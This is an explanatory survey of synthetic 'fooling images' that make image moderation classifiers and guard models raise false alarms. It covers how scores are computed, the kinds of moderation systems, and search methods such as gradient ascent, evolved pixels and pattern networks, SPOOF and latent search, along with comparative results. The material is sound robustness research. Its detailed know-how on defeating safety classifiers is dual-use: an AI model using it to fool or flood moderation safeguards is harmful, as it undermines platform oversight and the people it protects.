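# Synthetic images that trigger false alarms in image moderation classifiers

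## What counts as a synthetic false positive in image moderation?

*Pitch Dream* is an abstract screen print in four layers of ink, made in 2018 by the New Zealand artist Tom White. Google's SafeSearch labelled photographs of it "Adult", Amazon's moderation service labelled them "Explicit Nudity", and Yahoo's open_nsfw model labelled them "NSFW" (not safe for work).

Websites that accept pictures from the public often run each upload through a moderation classifier, a model that scores images for prohibited content such as nudity or violence so that the platform can block them or send them for review. A false positive occurs when the classifier flags an image that does not contain the prohibited content. Some ordinary photographs cause false positives by accident. Synthetic false positives are made by a program that generates an image, checks a classifier's score, and keeps changing the image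 until the score is high. The result may look like television static, wallpaper, or White's print. Whether such a picture counts as a mistake depends on how the classifier makes its decisions and what its makers intended it to catch.

### From pixels to a verdict

A classifier receives an image as an array of numbers, usually three per pixel (red, green and blue). A neural network multiplies and adds these numbers over many rounds, with a simple nonlinear step between rounds, and outputs one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any real number, and people usually read a higher one as more evidence for the class.

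Logits have no fixed scale, so most classifiers convert them into something between 0 and 1. Where the classes exclude each other, the usual conversion is softmax: raise e to the power of each logit, then divide each result by the sum of all of them. The outputs add up to 1. For a filter with two outputs, "explicit" with logit a and "safe" with logit b, this gives

p(explicit) = e^a / (e^a + e^b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(a − b))

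Suppose an image gets 4 for explicit and 1 for safe. Then e^4 is about 54.6, e^1 is about 2.7, and the score is 54.6 / 57.3, or 0.953. Suppose a second image gets 4 and −2. Now e^−2 is only about 0.14 and the score is 0.998. The second image has no more evidence for explicit content than the first. It has less evidence for being safe, and that alone raised the score. As the right-hand form of the equation shows, only the gap between the logits matters, so −1 and −7 also give 0.998, even though the explicit logit is now below zero. (One could object that reading a single logit as "the evidence" was always loose, since training with softmax constrains only the gaps too. That's fair, but it is no help to a platform that receives 0.998 and takes it for a strong finding of nudity.)

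So a search for a high score can succeed by lowering the scores of rival classes. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images to fool a network that sorts pictures into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The images scored lower for cats and dogs than for most other classes. One explanation they offered is that the network has so many cat and dog classes that an image scoring high for one breed tends to score high for similar breeds too, and softmax then splits the total among them. The other is that ImageNet has more cat and dog pictures, which may make the network harder to fool on those classes. If the first explanation is right, a nudity filter with two outputs should be easy to fool because it has only one rival class to suppress, though this extrapolates from object recognition.

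The alternative is the sigmoid, 1 / (1 + e^−a), which converts each logit on its own. A logit of 4 gives 0.982 whatever the other outputs are. It suits systems where several labels can apply at once. OpenAI's *Moderation* guide shows scores of 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence for a frame from a war film. These add up to more than 1, so the two categories cannot share one softmax. Hive's *Visual Moderation*, the documentation of a commercial moderation service, describes a mixture of the two approaches. The model has many "heads", each a small group of classes whose scores sum to 1, and one head's scores do not constrain another's. The head for sexual content divides its total among explicit, suggestive and neither.

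A platform turns a score into a decision by comparing it with a threshold. Hive suggests starting at 0.9, which flags an image with logits of 4 and 1 but not one with logits of 4 and 2 (a score of 0.881). Hive also advises customers to analyse thresholds on a natural distribution of their own data. That is sensible, but a threshold chosen from ordinary uploads is a poor guide to how often a score of 0.9 is right for an image that somebody optimised to reach it.

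It also matters which flagged images a person sees. The *Amazon Rekognition Content Moderation* page from AWS, Amazon's cloud business, proposes human judgement for low-confidence predictions from Rekognition, its image analysis service. A synthetic image that successfully triggers a false alarm would have a high score, so no one would review it. Google Cloud gives an example in which people review everything from the middle likelihood upwards, so a reviewer would at least see the image.

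### The kinds of moderation system

The oldest systems in use are networks with fixed labels, such as open_nsfw, which Yahoo released in 2016. According to the project description in Ecosyste.ms' *yahoo/open_nsfw*, the developers took a network trained to recognise ImageNet's object classes and trained it further on images that editors had labelled as suitable for work or not. It gives each image a score between 0 and 1. An image that scores below 0.2 is probably safe, and one that scores above 0.8 is probably NSFW. The developers leave it to users to decide how to treat scores in between. The model is small, with about 5.9 million parameters in a 24 MB file, according to Wolfram's *Yahoo Open NSFW Model V1*. Yahoo has archived the project, but GitHub's *Open-NSFW 2* page offers a version for current software. Anyone with the file can calculate how each pixel affects the score, which researchers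 call white-box access. NudeNet, another free nudity classifier, is the same general type of model.

A second family builds on CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into one space, where closeness is read as a match between them. Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *UnsafeBench*, a comparison of image safety classifiers, describe several:

- Q16 measures how close the image lies to two points in the space, one for morally positive pictures and one for morally negative ones, and picks the closer. Its developers began with ordinary sentences ("This image is positive") and adjusted the corresponding points on a labelled set of 2,941 images.
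- The filter inside the image generator Stable Diffusion stores the positions of 20 sensitive concepts, such as "nude" and "sex". It blocks an image that comes too close to any of them.
- The detector that the data provider LAION uses on its datasets puts a small trained network on top of CLIP's image output.

Q16, like softmax, is comparative, because it classifies an image by which of two points is nearer. Stable Diffusion's filter has a list of sensitive concepts but no "safe" concept to compete with them, so an image can trigger it only by landing near something on the list.

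Then there are hosted services, where a customer sends an image over the internet and gets back a judgement without ever handling the model. This is black-box access. The services differ a good deal in how much they reveal:

- Google Cloud's *Detect explicit content (SafeSearch)* returns no number at all. It covers five categories (adult, spoof, medical, violence and racy) and gives each a word on a scale from VERY_UNLIKELY to VERY_LIKELY.
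- Amazon returns labels in a hierarchy of up to three levels, each with a confidence from 0 to 100. Unless the customer asks otherwise, AWS's *ModerationLabel* reference says, the service reports only labels at 50 or above.
- Hive returns the scores of every head. Its main product now needs an annual contract, with a demonstration version limited to 100 requests a day, and the company points smaller customers to a self-service vision-language model.
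- OpenAI's endpoint is free and accepts images as well as text. It has 13 categories, but only six of them (self-harm and its two subtypes, sexual content, violence and graphic violence) apply to images. For an image without text, the other seven always come back as 0.

Providers also replace their models, sometimes without changing the name of the service. OpenAI warns that customers who rely on its scores may need to recalibrate over time. Bailey's (2018) *AI Artists Expose “Kinks” In Algorithmic Censorship* reports that Amazon scored another of White's prints 92.4% for "explicit nudity", which was then a top-level label. AWS's *Testing Content Moderation version 7 and transforming the API response* explains that the top-level label in version 7 is "Explicit", with nudity beneath it. The 2018 score therefore comes from a model that Amazon has since retired. The service continues, although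 AWS's *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes* notice closed its bulk image analysis to new customers from 30 April 2026.

Guard models, the newest kind, are vision-language models that judge whether a request, with its image and text, breaks a safety policy. *ProGuard* (2025) defines the task formally. The guard receives a query, a list of prohibited categories and, optionally, another model's response. It labels the query and the response "safe" or "unsafe", and names a category if either is unsafe. One example is Meta's 12-billion-parameter Llama Guard 4, which *GuardReasoner-Omni* (2026) describes as a cut-down and retrained version of a general Llama 4 model. *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026) tests more recent guard models, including NVIDIA's Nemotron-3.5-Content-Safety, SingGuard and Shieldstral.

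Some guards write out a chain of reasoning before the verdict, and others give a label in a single pass. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) compared a single-pass guard with 2 billion parameters to a reasoning guard with 3 billion. The single-pass guard was better at judging responses and took about 1/150 of the time, while the reasoning guard was better overall at judging requests. The paper also found that the reasoning guard gave almost none of its attention to the image when it produced its verdict. If that holds for other guards, a strange picture may not move a guard's verdict the way it moves open_nsfw's score.

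General-purpose vision-language models can also moderate images. Qu and colleagues prompted three of them to classify images as safe or unsafe. The answers were often long sentences, so another model sorted them into safe, unsafe and uncertain. A network like open_nsfw has no "uncertain" output. Its closest equivalent is a score near the middle of its range, and a search for high scores moves away from those.

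### When a flag is false

Whether a flag is false depends on what it is meant to detect, and this differs between classifiers. Yahoo's developers restricted open_nsfw to pornographic images and said that it does not address sketches or cartoons. White's print is outside that scope, so the model applied its NSFW label to a kind of image it had not been trained to judge. Google Cloud states that its "adult" category may include pornographic cartoons, so drawings are within its scope and Google's label for the print was wrong.

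Art makes false positives harder to define. Bailey complains that Facebook had removed pictures of the Venus of Willendorf, a prehistoric figurine of a naked woman. Hive's *Visual Moderation* defines a broad explicit class that includes artwork depicting nudity, and a separate "realistic" class that leaves out classical sculptures and paintings. Flagging the same photograph of a statue could be correct under the first class and a false positive under the second. Unclothed mannequins and Barbie dolls seem to be clean under both. A flagged abstract print with no body in it is a false positive under any of these rules. If an optimiser happens to produce a recognisable naked body, flagging the image is a true positive, however artificial the picture.

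People also do not always agree on the label. Three *UnsafeBench* researchers labelled 12,932 images as safe, unsafe or not applicable, with moderate agreement (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). They marked 2,786 images, over a fifth, as not applicable, mainly because they were too blurry or garbled to judge, and left them out of the benchmark. Excluding them is reasonable for measuring accuracy, but many synthetic images would probably be marked not applicable too, so a classifier's benchmark score is almost no guide to how it handles them.

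### The natural image manifold

Discussions of these images rely on the idea of a natural image manifold, the small region of all possible pixel arrays that contains the kinds of images cameras produce. In mathematics, a manifold is a smooth surface inside a larger space, like a sheet of paper in a room. A colour image of 256 by 256 pixels consists of 196,608 numbers, each with 256 possible values, so the number of possible images has more than 470,000 digits. Nearly all of them look like static. Photographs are connected to one another by small changes, such as moving the camera slightly or dimming the light. Images outside the region, including most arbitrary pixel arrays, are called off-manifold.

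The image manifold is an idealisation. Nobody has an equation for it or a test that shows whether an image lies on it. Sensor noise alone gives it thickness, since two photographs of the same scene yield different arrays. Uploads to a platform also include screenshots, scanned drawings and memes that no camera made. Qu and colleagues found that AI-generated images formed a separate cluster from real-world ones when mapped by content, and that the generated ones tended to be noisier and more complex. Few people would call those pictures off-manifold in the way that static is. It is probably better to think in terms of distance from ordinary photographs than of a hard boundary. White's print shows the trouble with such a boundary, because the moderation services received photographs of ink on paper, which a camera did produce.

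### Fooling images, adversarial examples and plain mistakes

Nguyen and colleagues introduced the term fooling image for an image synthesised to score highly for a class that people do not recognise in it. Some of their images looked like static, but the network classified them as familiar objects with over 99% confidence. They contrasted these with adversarial examples, which are natural images changed slightly so that a model misclassifies them. Shortly before, for example, researchers had changed a photograph of a lion so slightly that a person could not see the difference, and the network labelled it a library.

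Adversarial examples and fooling images are both found by search. For an adversarial example, the search starts from a real photograph x and looks for a change d that makes the model misclassify x + d. Every entry of d must be smaller than some limit, which keeps the picture looking the same. A fooling image doesn't have to stay close to any photograph, so the search looks for whatever image maximises p(explicit), restricted only by the form in which the program represents the picture.

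The familiar worry about adversarial examples in moderation is evasion, where somebody alters a prohibited picture so that it passes. The artist Mario Klingemann, quoted by Bailey, welcomed this as a way around censorship. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines the reverse in multimodal guard models, where an attacker manipulates safe inputs so that the guard classifies them as unsafe. These are deliberate false positives, but if the attacker starts with a photograph and changes it only slightly, they are adversarial examples, not fooling images.

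A false positive is an ordinary mistake if nobody searched for an image that would trigger the classifier, as when someone uploads an untouched photograph and the classifier wrongly flags it. False positives on pictures from an image generator are ordinary too, at least when the person who wrote the prompt wasn't trying to trigger the filter. If Stable Diffusion draws a sand dune and a nudity filter flags it, the mistake is still ordinary, although the picture is synthetic in the everyday sense.

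## How are these images made?

A fooling image comes out of a search, and the searches in the research literature differ in three ways. The parameterisation is the form in which the program stores the picture while working on it. That may be raw pixels, a few strokes of ink, or a code that another network turns into a picture. The objective is the number the program tries to raise, such as the score for one class. The search procedure chooses what to try next. Bareeva, Höhne and colleagues (2025), in *Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots*, give a formula for one family of these searches, and it fits the others too:

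q* = arg max_q f(φ(q))

Here q is the stored form, φ turns it into an image, f is the objective, and q* is the q that makes f largest. In practice, a search stops at an image that scores well enough rather than at the true maximum, and two runs usually stop at different images.

The program needs the model's weights to follow a gradient, but it can search by trial and error using only the scores the model returns, as long as they are fine-grained enough to show a small improvement.

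| Method | What the search changes | How it finds improvements | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | Pixels, or the strengths of waves that add up to an image | Follows the slope of the objective | White-box |
| Evolved pixels | Pixels | Random mutation, keeping the best | Scores only |
| Evolved pattern networks | A small network that computes each pixel's colour | Random mutation, keeping the best | Scores only |
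| Single-pixel search | One colour value at a time | Keeps any random change that helps | Scores only |
| Latent-space search | The input code of an image generator | Samples around the best codes so far | Scores only |
| Ink drawings | Strokes and inks | Random changes to the drawing | Scores only |

### Neurons, classes and captions

Most of the technique comes from research into what the units inside a network respond to. Activation maximisation means searching for the input that most strongly activates a chosen neuron or class output. When the search generates the image, researchers usually call it feature visualisation. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes the possible objectives for GoogLeNet, a network trained on ImageNet. The search can maximise one neuron at one position in the image, a channel (the same detector at every position), a class's logit,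 or its probability after softmax.

Exciting a neuron is different from raising a class score. A neuron partway through the network responds to something like fur or a curved edge, and its activation doesn't have to exceed that of other neurons. The class score combines many such neurons. One neuron that Olah and colleagues examined responded to cats, foxes and cars. An image that strongly excites that neuron may barely raise the score of any particular class. An image can also get a high class score by moderately exciting many neurons.

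The probability brings a further complication. For the two-output filter, with its "explicit" logit a and "safe" logit b, the slope of the explicit score p with respect to the pixels is

∇p = p (1 − p) (∇a − ∇b)

Because of the bracket, the search gains as much from lowering b as from raising a. The factor in front is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.001 when p is 0.001, so a search that starts from an image with a very low score barely moves at first. Olah and colleagues got better-looking pictures from logits than from probabilities. The standard explanation is that a search on probabilities can take the shortcut of lowering the scores of rival classes. They suggest another explanation, that softmax is hard to optimise through. But they also tried optimising the logarithm of the probability, which removes the factor p from the formula, and saw no improvement, which counts somewhat against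 their suggestion.

With CLIP, the objective is closeness to a text. The model turns the image into a list of numbers g and the text into a list f, and the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

s = (g · f) / (|g| |f|)

A similarity of 1 means the image and caption vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. Real pictures reach only about 0.3 with captions that fit them well, which leaves a lot of room for higher scores. In *Fooling Contrastive Language-Image Pre-trained Models with CLIPMasterPrints* (2023), Freiberger, Kun and colleagues looked for single images that match many captions at once, including the titles of ten famous artworks. They maximized the lowest of the similarities, so each step worked on the caption that the image matched worst. If they had maximized the average, the search could have matched a few captions very well and neglected the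 rest.

### Following the gradient

Dumitru Erhan and colleagues described activation maximisation by gradient ascent in 2009. The rule, as it stands in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (2025), is

x ← x + η ∂f/∂x

The program runs the image x through the network to get f, then runs the calculation backwards once to get the slope of f for every pixel value. It moves each value a little in the direction that raises f, with η as the step size, and repeats. Access to the weights makes this much faster, because without them the program would have to change every pixel value one at a time to get the same slopes.

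Nguyen and colleagues ran this search on AlexNet, an early ImageNet classifier. They began with the average ImageNet picture, added a little random noise so that each run started from a different point, and stopped when the network assigned the target class 99.99% confidence. The resulting images were mostly unrecognisable.

Unconstrained gradient ascent produces fine, high-contrast speckle. Olah and colleagues call this speckle a kind of optical illusion for networks. They don't fully understand it, but they attribute part of it to layers that shrink the image as it passes through. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels twice and others once. When the calculation runs backwards, the pixels covered twice get larger gradients, and a checkerboard pattern builds up in the image. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph mostly have similar colours, but in these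 images they differ sharply throughout. Of the images made with gradients, these are probably the least like photographs.

People who wanted to learn something from the pictures therefore added regularisers, which are penalties or operations that push the search towards more natural images. The simplest is weight decay. After subtracting the average image, Nguyen and colleagues multiplied every value by 0.99 at each step. If the gradient pushes a pixel by a constant amount u at every step, the pixel settles about 100u from the average, where the decay removes as much as the push adds. A pixel whose push keeps changing sign stays close to the average, so only consistent pushes move a pixel far. Earlier pictures made with this kind of penalty had shown dog faces and fox ears.

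They also tried a slight blur after each step, with a weaker decay, and set the faintest fifth of the pixels to zero. Decay and blur have the same strength at any step size, so smaller steps increase their relative effect. With these changes, some pictures became clearer, but many classes never reached 99%. A related penalty, total variation, penalizes differences between neighbouring pixels. Blur and total variation both remove real edges along with the noise.

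Another way to reduce the speckle is jitter, which shifts, rotates or rescales the image at random before every step. A checkerboard works only while it lines up with the grid of the network's filters, so a shift of one pixel disrupts it, but a dog's ear is still recognizable after a shift of a few pixels. At each of 2,560 steps, Olah and colleagues shifted the image by up to 16 pixels, rescaled it by up to 5%, rotated it by up to 5 degrees and then shifted it again by up to 8 pixels.

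Their other main technique changes how the program represents the image (the parameterisation). Any image is a sum of waves, some broad and some fine, so the program can store the strength of each wave instead of the pixels (a Fourier representation). They scaled the waves to have equal energy and separated the colour channels in a similar way, since red, green and blue tend to rise and fall together in photographs. The program can still produce every image that pixels can represent, and the best image is the same, but the direction of steepest improvement changes, so broad shapes form sooner than speckle. The researchers couldn't tell whether this only speeds up the search or also steers it to different results, because the search was still improving when they gave it exponentially more steps.

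These methods produce dreamlike pictures of their subject, with eyes, fur or curves repeated across the frame. The pictures are closer to natural images than speckle is, but they don't look like photographs. The method has changed little since. *SALVE* (2025) describes the same mixture of decay, total variation and random transformations. Its targets are features from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into components, ideally with one meaning each.

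### Searching with scores alone

Evolutionary algorithms can make these images without using gradients. Nguyen and colleagues randomly altered a population of images and used the network's scores to choose which ones to keep. In their direct encoding, an image has three integers (hue, saturation and brightness) for each of 256 by 256 pixels, all random at the start. Each integer initially has a 10% chance of being changed by a random amount, and that chance halves every 1,000 generations.

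Under that schedule, a mutation alters nearly 20,000 numbers at the start and about 19 after 10,000 generations. After 15,000 it alters less than one on average, so most offspring are exact copies of their parents. If the runs followed the schedule as the paper states it, the last quarter of a 20,000-generation run did almost nothing, which may be one reason this method reached high scores for so few ImageNet classes.

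The selection algorithm, MAP-Elites, evolves images for all the classes in one run. It keeps an archive of the highest-scoring image so far for each class. The program picks a random image from the archive, mutates it, runs it through the network, and stores the mutant for every class where it outscores the current image. An image evolving toward "starfish" can therefore replace the one stored for "baseball" if it scores higher there, and later mutations can build on it. The researchers report that evolving one class at a time gave similar results but took more computation. The archive would be of little use for a nudity filter with only two outputs.

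Directly evolved images look like television static. Noise in which every pixel is independent has as much energy at high spatial frequencies (fine detail) as at low ones (broad patterns). Photographs have most of their energy at low frequencies, so static is very unlike a photograph by this measure.

The same team's other encoding produces much tidier pictures. A compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN) is a small network that takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its colour, and the program runs it once for every pixel to draw the image. Its units use functions such as sine and Gaussian curves, which produce patterns in the picture. A Gaussian curve has the same value at x and −x, so feeding it the horizontal coordinate makes the left half mirror the right. A sine of the vertical coordinate gives repeating bands. Evolution begins with networks that have no hidden units, so early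 pictures are simple, and it changes the connections, their weights and the choice of functions. One mutation can alter the whole image, whereas a mutation in the direct encoding alters scattered pixels.

CPPN images resemble wallpaper, logos or textile patterns. Some contain a hint of the target: the evolved "baseball" has red stitching on white, and the "remote control" has a grid of buttons. Their smooth areas and clean edges make them more like photographs than static is, but their repetition is far too regular and they lack natural texture. CPPNs can also produce recognisable pictures. On the website Picbreeder, where people chose which CPPN images would breed, users evolved pictures that they could name, and the ImageNet network often gave those pictures related labels. The difference came from the objective of a high score, which requires features that set a class apart from the others.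 An image can have those features without the rest of the object.

Gupta, Adami and Dolson (2025), in *SPOOF*, repeated both evolutionary methods on newer networks and then proposed a much simpler method. SPOOF starts from an entirely black image. At each step, it randomly picks a pixel, one of that pixel's three colour channels, and a new brightness for that channel. It keeps the change if the classifier's score for the target class rises, and otherwise undoes it. The standard run makes 50,000 such attempts for each class. This approach, which improves a single image instead of evolving a population, is called greedy hill climbing.

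On ImageNet classifiers, the search usually doesn't get stuck early, even though it tests single changes and never accepts a temporary loss. This suggests that small improvements are available from nearly everywhere, at least for these models. The finished images are black with scattered coloured dots. The search typically changed 1.25% of the pixels (about 630 out of 50,176) on ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, and 3.62% on the transformer ViT-B/16. The most similar photograph may be a badly exposed night sky. Starting from a white canvas also works, though a little more slowly, and random pixels are the worst starting point.

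All of these searches need a score that changes when an image gets slightly closer to fooling the classifier. Gupta and colleagues ran the models themselves and read the probabilities directly. If a classifier answered only "safe" or "explicit", SPOOF would have no score to improve until a change happened to flip the answer.

### Searching inside a generator

An image generator contains a decoder, a network that turns a short list of numbers (the latent code) into a picture. Searching over codes instead of pixels makes the problem smaller. Freiberger and colleagues used the decoder from the first version of Stable Diffusion with images of 336 by 336 pixels. Each image has 338,688 pixel values, but its code has only 7,056 numbers, 48 times fewer. That is few enough for the search method CMA-ES, which would be impractical on raw pixels.

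CMA-ES keeps a probability distribution over the space of codes. In each round it samples about 31 codes, decodes them into pictures and uses CLIP to score how well each picture matches the captions. It then shifts the distribution towards the better codes and stretches it along the directions that have led to higher scores. The artwork experiment took 18,000 rounds, or roughly 560,000 pictures, while gradient ascent on the pixels took 1,000 steps and reached higher scores. The idea came from work on fingerprints, in which researchers searched a generator's codes for synthetic prints that match many real fingers.

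Freiberger and colleagues used only Stable Diffusion's decoder, its final rendering stage, and skipped the many diffusion steps that normally arrange a code into a scene. The decoder limits an image's texture more than its content, so the resulting picture may not make sense. Freiberger and colleagues count the results among images that people find unrecognisable or unrelated to the captions.

They also tried the same objective starting from a photograph, allowing each pixel value to change by at most 15 on a scale of 0 to 255. Limits of 10 or less gave poor results. The result at 15 is an adversarial example, with the photograph still visible under some odd patterning. The similarity between CLIP's representations of the original and altered photographs was only 0.29. The altered image was close to a real photograph in pixels but far from it in CLIP's representation space, so whether an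 image is "off-manifold" depends on where one measures the distance.

Stronger generators bring the search much closer to natural images. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that optimised pictures excite a feature strongly but drift away from real images, while photographs picked from a dataset are real but may excite it weakly. They propose sampling from

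q(x) ∝ p(x) · exp(β s(x))

where p(x) is how likely x is as a natural image, s(x) is the feature's activation, and β sets how much the activation counts. With β at 0 this gives ordinary pictures. As β grows, pictures that excite the feature become more common, but an image that p makes practically impossible stays rare unless its activation is enormous. A diffusion model supplies p, and the activation steers it while it draws. The formula puts a dial on something that the older regularisers controlled by trial and error. Applied to a filter's explicit score, a search of this kind would tend to find either real nudity or natural-looking false alarms, and the more natural the false alarms looked, the more they would resemble ordinary mistakes.

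Olah and colleagues had already pointed out that the better a generator is at drawing dogs, the harder it becomes to tell whether a dog in the picture came from the model under study or from the generator.

### Drawing with a few inks

Tom White restricts the picture differently, allowing only what a printer can put on paper. *Synthetic Abstractions* (White, 2018) and an earlier essay, *Perception Engines*, describe a program with three modules that closely match the three choices. A "drawing system" defines the possible marks, a "creative objective" scores them, and a "planning system" proposes changes. The marks are strokes, and the planning system varies their position, thickness and colour by random search, without gradients, over hundreds to thousands of rounds. White's first printer was a Riso machine, which works rather like screen printing, and the prints used about six inks.

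The objective was a high score for one ImageNet class from several networks at once, six of them in the case of a print of a tick. Physical prints posed a problem that digital images don't have, because a finished print never matches the file exactly. White treated each source of variation as a range of possible outcomes and made the search cope with all of them:

- The paper goes through the printer separately for each colour, so the layers never line up perfectly. The program shifted the layers slightly against each other at random.
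- Ink looks different under different lamps. White photographed the paper and inks in several kinds of light, and the program simulated those conditions.
- Nobody knows where a viewer will stand. The program tilted the image in perspective, mostly during the final refinement.

This has a similar effect to jitter, but uses printing errors instead of pixel shifts. A design that depends on exact positioning loses its score when a layer is misaligned.

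*From Language Games to Drawing Games* (2020) credits the ensemble and these variations with avoiding the false positives that a single network is prone to. The ensemble can't be the whole explanation, because Nguyen and colleagues evolved CPPN images against the average score of three different networks and still got unrecognisable pictures with at least 90% confidence for 231 of the 1,000 classes. Limiting the program to a few bold strokes probably matters at least as much, because it prevents the program from drawing speckle.

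The prints have flat colours and thick shapes. *Aesthetics of Neural Network Art* (2019) describes them as abstract arrangements that share some of the statistics of natural images, and compares them to abstract expressionist painting. In *Shared Visual Abstractions*, White (2019) measured the classifiers' scores on photographs of the printed sheets. A photograph of the tick print is an ordinary picture of paper, but it looks nothing like the training photographs of ticks. White later made *Pitch Dream* by using the same program on nudity filters.

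### Why the pictures can mislead

In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) tested whether an image that maximises an output shows what that output detects, and found good reasons not to assume so.

The researchers first modified Inception-V1 (also called GoogLeNet) by wiring a unit that responds to feathers and another that responds to, for example, doughnuts into a circuit of six units. One of the six is a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the noisy pictures that arise during a visualisation search, with 99.49% accuracy. When the input is a photograph, the circuit passes on the feather signal, and otherwise it passes on the doughnut signal. Anyone who visualises the combined unit therefore sees a doughnut, although the unit ignores doughnuts in photographs. Doing this to every unit of the last layer lowered the network's accuracy only from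 69.1% to 68.7%.

In a separate method that needed no classifier, the team added units to a ResNet-50 that stay inactive unless an activation exceeds anything that natural images cause. Visualisations routinely exceed that level, so only they activated the added units, and the visualisations of all 512 units in a layer came out nearly the same. The network's accuracy didn't change.

Few networks are deliberately sabotaged, so the more important test used an ordinary Inception-V1. If a cat visualisation shows which features the network uses to recognise cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as cat photographs do. The researchers compared activations layer by layer on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualisations scored around 0 through the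 first two thirds of the network, and the similarity rose only towards the final layers, where the network classifies the image. The test covered one visualisation method on one fairly old network, and the mismatch may be smaller for images that stay closer to photographs.

They also proved a general limit. Suppose somebody knows the inputs that give a unit its highest and lowest values, and those values, and has to predict its response to a new image. Without further knowledge of the function, no method of prediction can guarantee an error below half of the unit's range, which is what one gets by always guessing the midpoint. Knowing the height and position of a mountain's summit says little about the slopes. The limit holds for neural networks in general and even for some much simpler functions. (It is a worst-case result, however. It rules out a guarantee and leaves open how often visualisations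 of trained networks mislead in practice, which is why the layer-by-layer test carries more weight.)

The image with the highest activation may not be the best one to show. *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) reports visualisations from a model that predicts brain responses. For a brain region that responds to faces, several runs from different starting points all produced something face-like, but the run with the highest activation wasn't clearly the most face-like. The paper recommends choosing examples by eye from several runs.

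A synthetic image that raises a filter's explicit score is enough to show a false positive, but it is poor evidence of how the filter recognises nudity in ordinary uploads. Geirhos and colleagues advise using visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always looking at real images alongside them. Bareeva and colleagues showed that further training alone can make a feature's visualisation display something unrelated, and they give similar advice. In their experiments, the photographs that activated the feature most strongly were still largely the same after this training.

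## How much does success depend on the method?

In the first comparison of methods, Nguyen and colleagues ran two evolutionary searches on AlexNet. Images evolved with pattern networks (CPPNs) had a median confidence of 88.11% across the 1,000 ImageNet classes. Images evolved directly as raw pixels had a median of 21.59% after four times as many generations, although 45 classes reached 99% or more. When the researchers removed some of the repeated elements from the CPPN images by hand, confidence often fell slightly. These results suggested that static was usually a poor way to fool a network trained on photographs, and that a fooling image needed stripes, symmetry or repeated shapes.

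They had seen no such gap on LeNet, a small network that reads handwritten digits, where both kinds of evolution reached a median confidence of 99.99% within 200 generations. They hypothesized that LeNet was easy to fool because it had been trained on only 60,000 digits, so they moved to AlexNet, which had been trained on 1.3 million photographs. Only the raw-pixel result fitted this hypothesis. AlexNet's median confidence on 50,000 real photographs was 60.3%. On the photographs it classified correctly, the median was 86.7%, about the same as for the CPPN images.

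Even then, there was reason to doubt that patterns were necessary. CPPN images are also arrays of pixels, so raw-pixel evolution could in principle have produced any of them. Gradient ascent, which also works on raw pixels, raised AlexNet's confidence to 99.99% on the 20 classes that the researchers showed. The low figure for raw-pixel evolution reflected how slowly that search found good images, and it may catch up with more time.

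### The same methods with more queries

Gupta and colleagues repeated both experiments, first with the original settings and then with many more queries, where one query is one image run through the classifier. The original raw-pixel run evaluated 400 images in each of 20,000 generations. That is 8 million queries, or 8,000 for each of the 1,000 classes. The original CPPN run used 2,000 queries per class. The extended runs of both methods evaluated 1,000 images in each of 50,000 generations, or 50,000 queries per class, the same as the standard SPOOF run.

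The original settings gave 90.81% and 25.89% on AlexNet, close to the old figures. The table shows the median percentage confidence in the target class over five random seeds, with the mean in brackets.

| Method | Queries per class | AlexNet | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern networks | 2,000 | 90.81 (76.74) | 51.62 (50.44) | 79.48 (69.10) |
| Pattern networks | 50,000 | 99.15 (91.43) | 81.82 (72.77) | 92.41 (87.23) |
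| Raw pixels | 8,000 | 25.89 (37.83) | 28.67 (35.02) | 95.08 (93.49) |
| Raw pixels | 50,000 | 99.91 (93.76) | 79.51 (71.52) | 99.49 (99.13) |
| SPOOF | 50,000 | 96.85 (75.42) | 98.02 (79.53) | 99.61 (99.41) |

On AlexNet, the larger query budget raises raw-pixel evolution's result from 25.89% to 99.91%, slightly above that of the pattern networks. So the original gap came mostly from too few queries, and regular patterns helped only when the search was cut short.

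It is less clear which part of the larger budget improved the results, because the extended runs raised both the population, from 400 to 1,000, and the number of generations. If the re-run kept the original schedule, under which mutations almost stop before generation 20,000, the 30,000 added generations can have contributed very little, and the gain must have come from trying more images per generation early on. Someone who wanted to repeat the result with less compute would need to know which increase mattered.

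The target network matters about as much as the query budget. On ViT-B/16, a transformer, raw-pixel evolution reaches 95.08% with 8,000 queries, and pattern networks don't match that even with 50,000, which reverses the original ranking. ResNet-50 is the hardest of the three targets for both evolutionary methods, and both stay at around 80% even with extra queries.

Gupta and colleagues conclude that ViT-B/16 is the easiest to fool, and their table supports this for methods that change individual pixels. SPOOF needs only about 13,700 queries to reach a median of 95% on it. With pattern networks, however, AlexNet is easier at both budgets. The hardest network also changes with SPOOF, whose lowest median and lowest mean are both on AlexNet. The ranking depends too much on the attack for a platform to use it to choose a safer architecture. The comparison also includes only one transformer and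 two convolutional networks, and the three differ in size, age and training as well as in design. It would take several more transformers to show that the transformer design makes a network easier to fool.

With 50,000 queries each, the three methods have similar medians on AlexNet (within about three points of one another) and ViT-B/16 (within about seven), but on ResNet-50 SPOOF is 16 points ahead of the next best method. Their computing times differ much more. On one NVIDIA H200 processor, the extended CPPN runs took between 74 and 78 hours to cover all the classes. Raw-pixel evolution took between two and six and a half hours, and SPOOF took 12 minutes on AlexNet and about 100 minutes on ViT-B/16.

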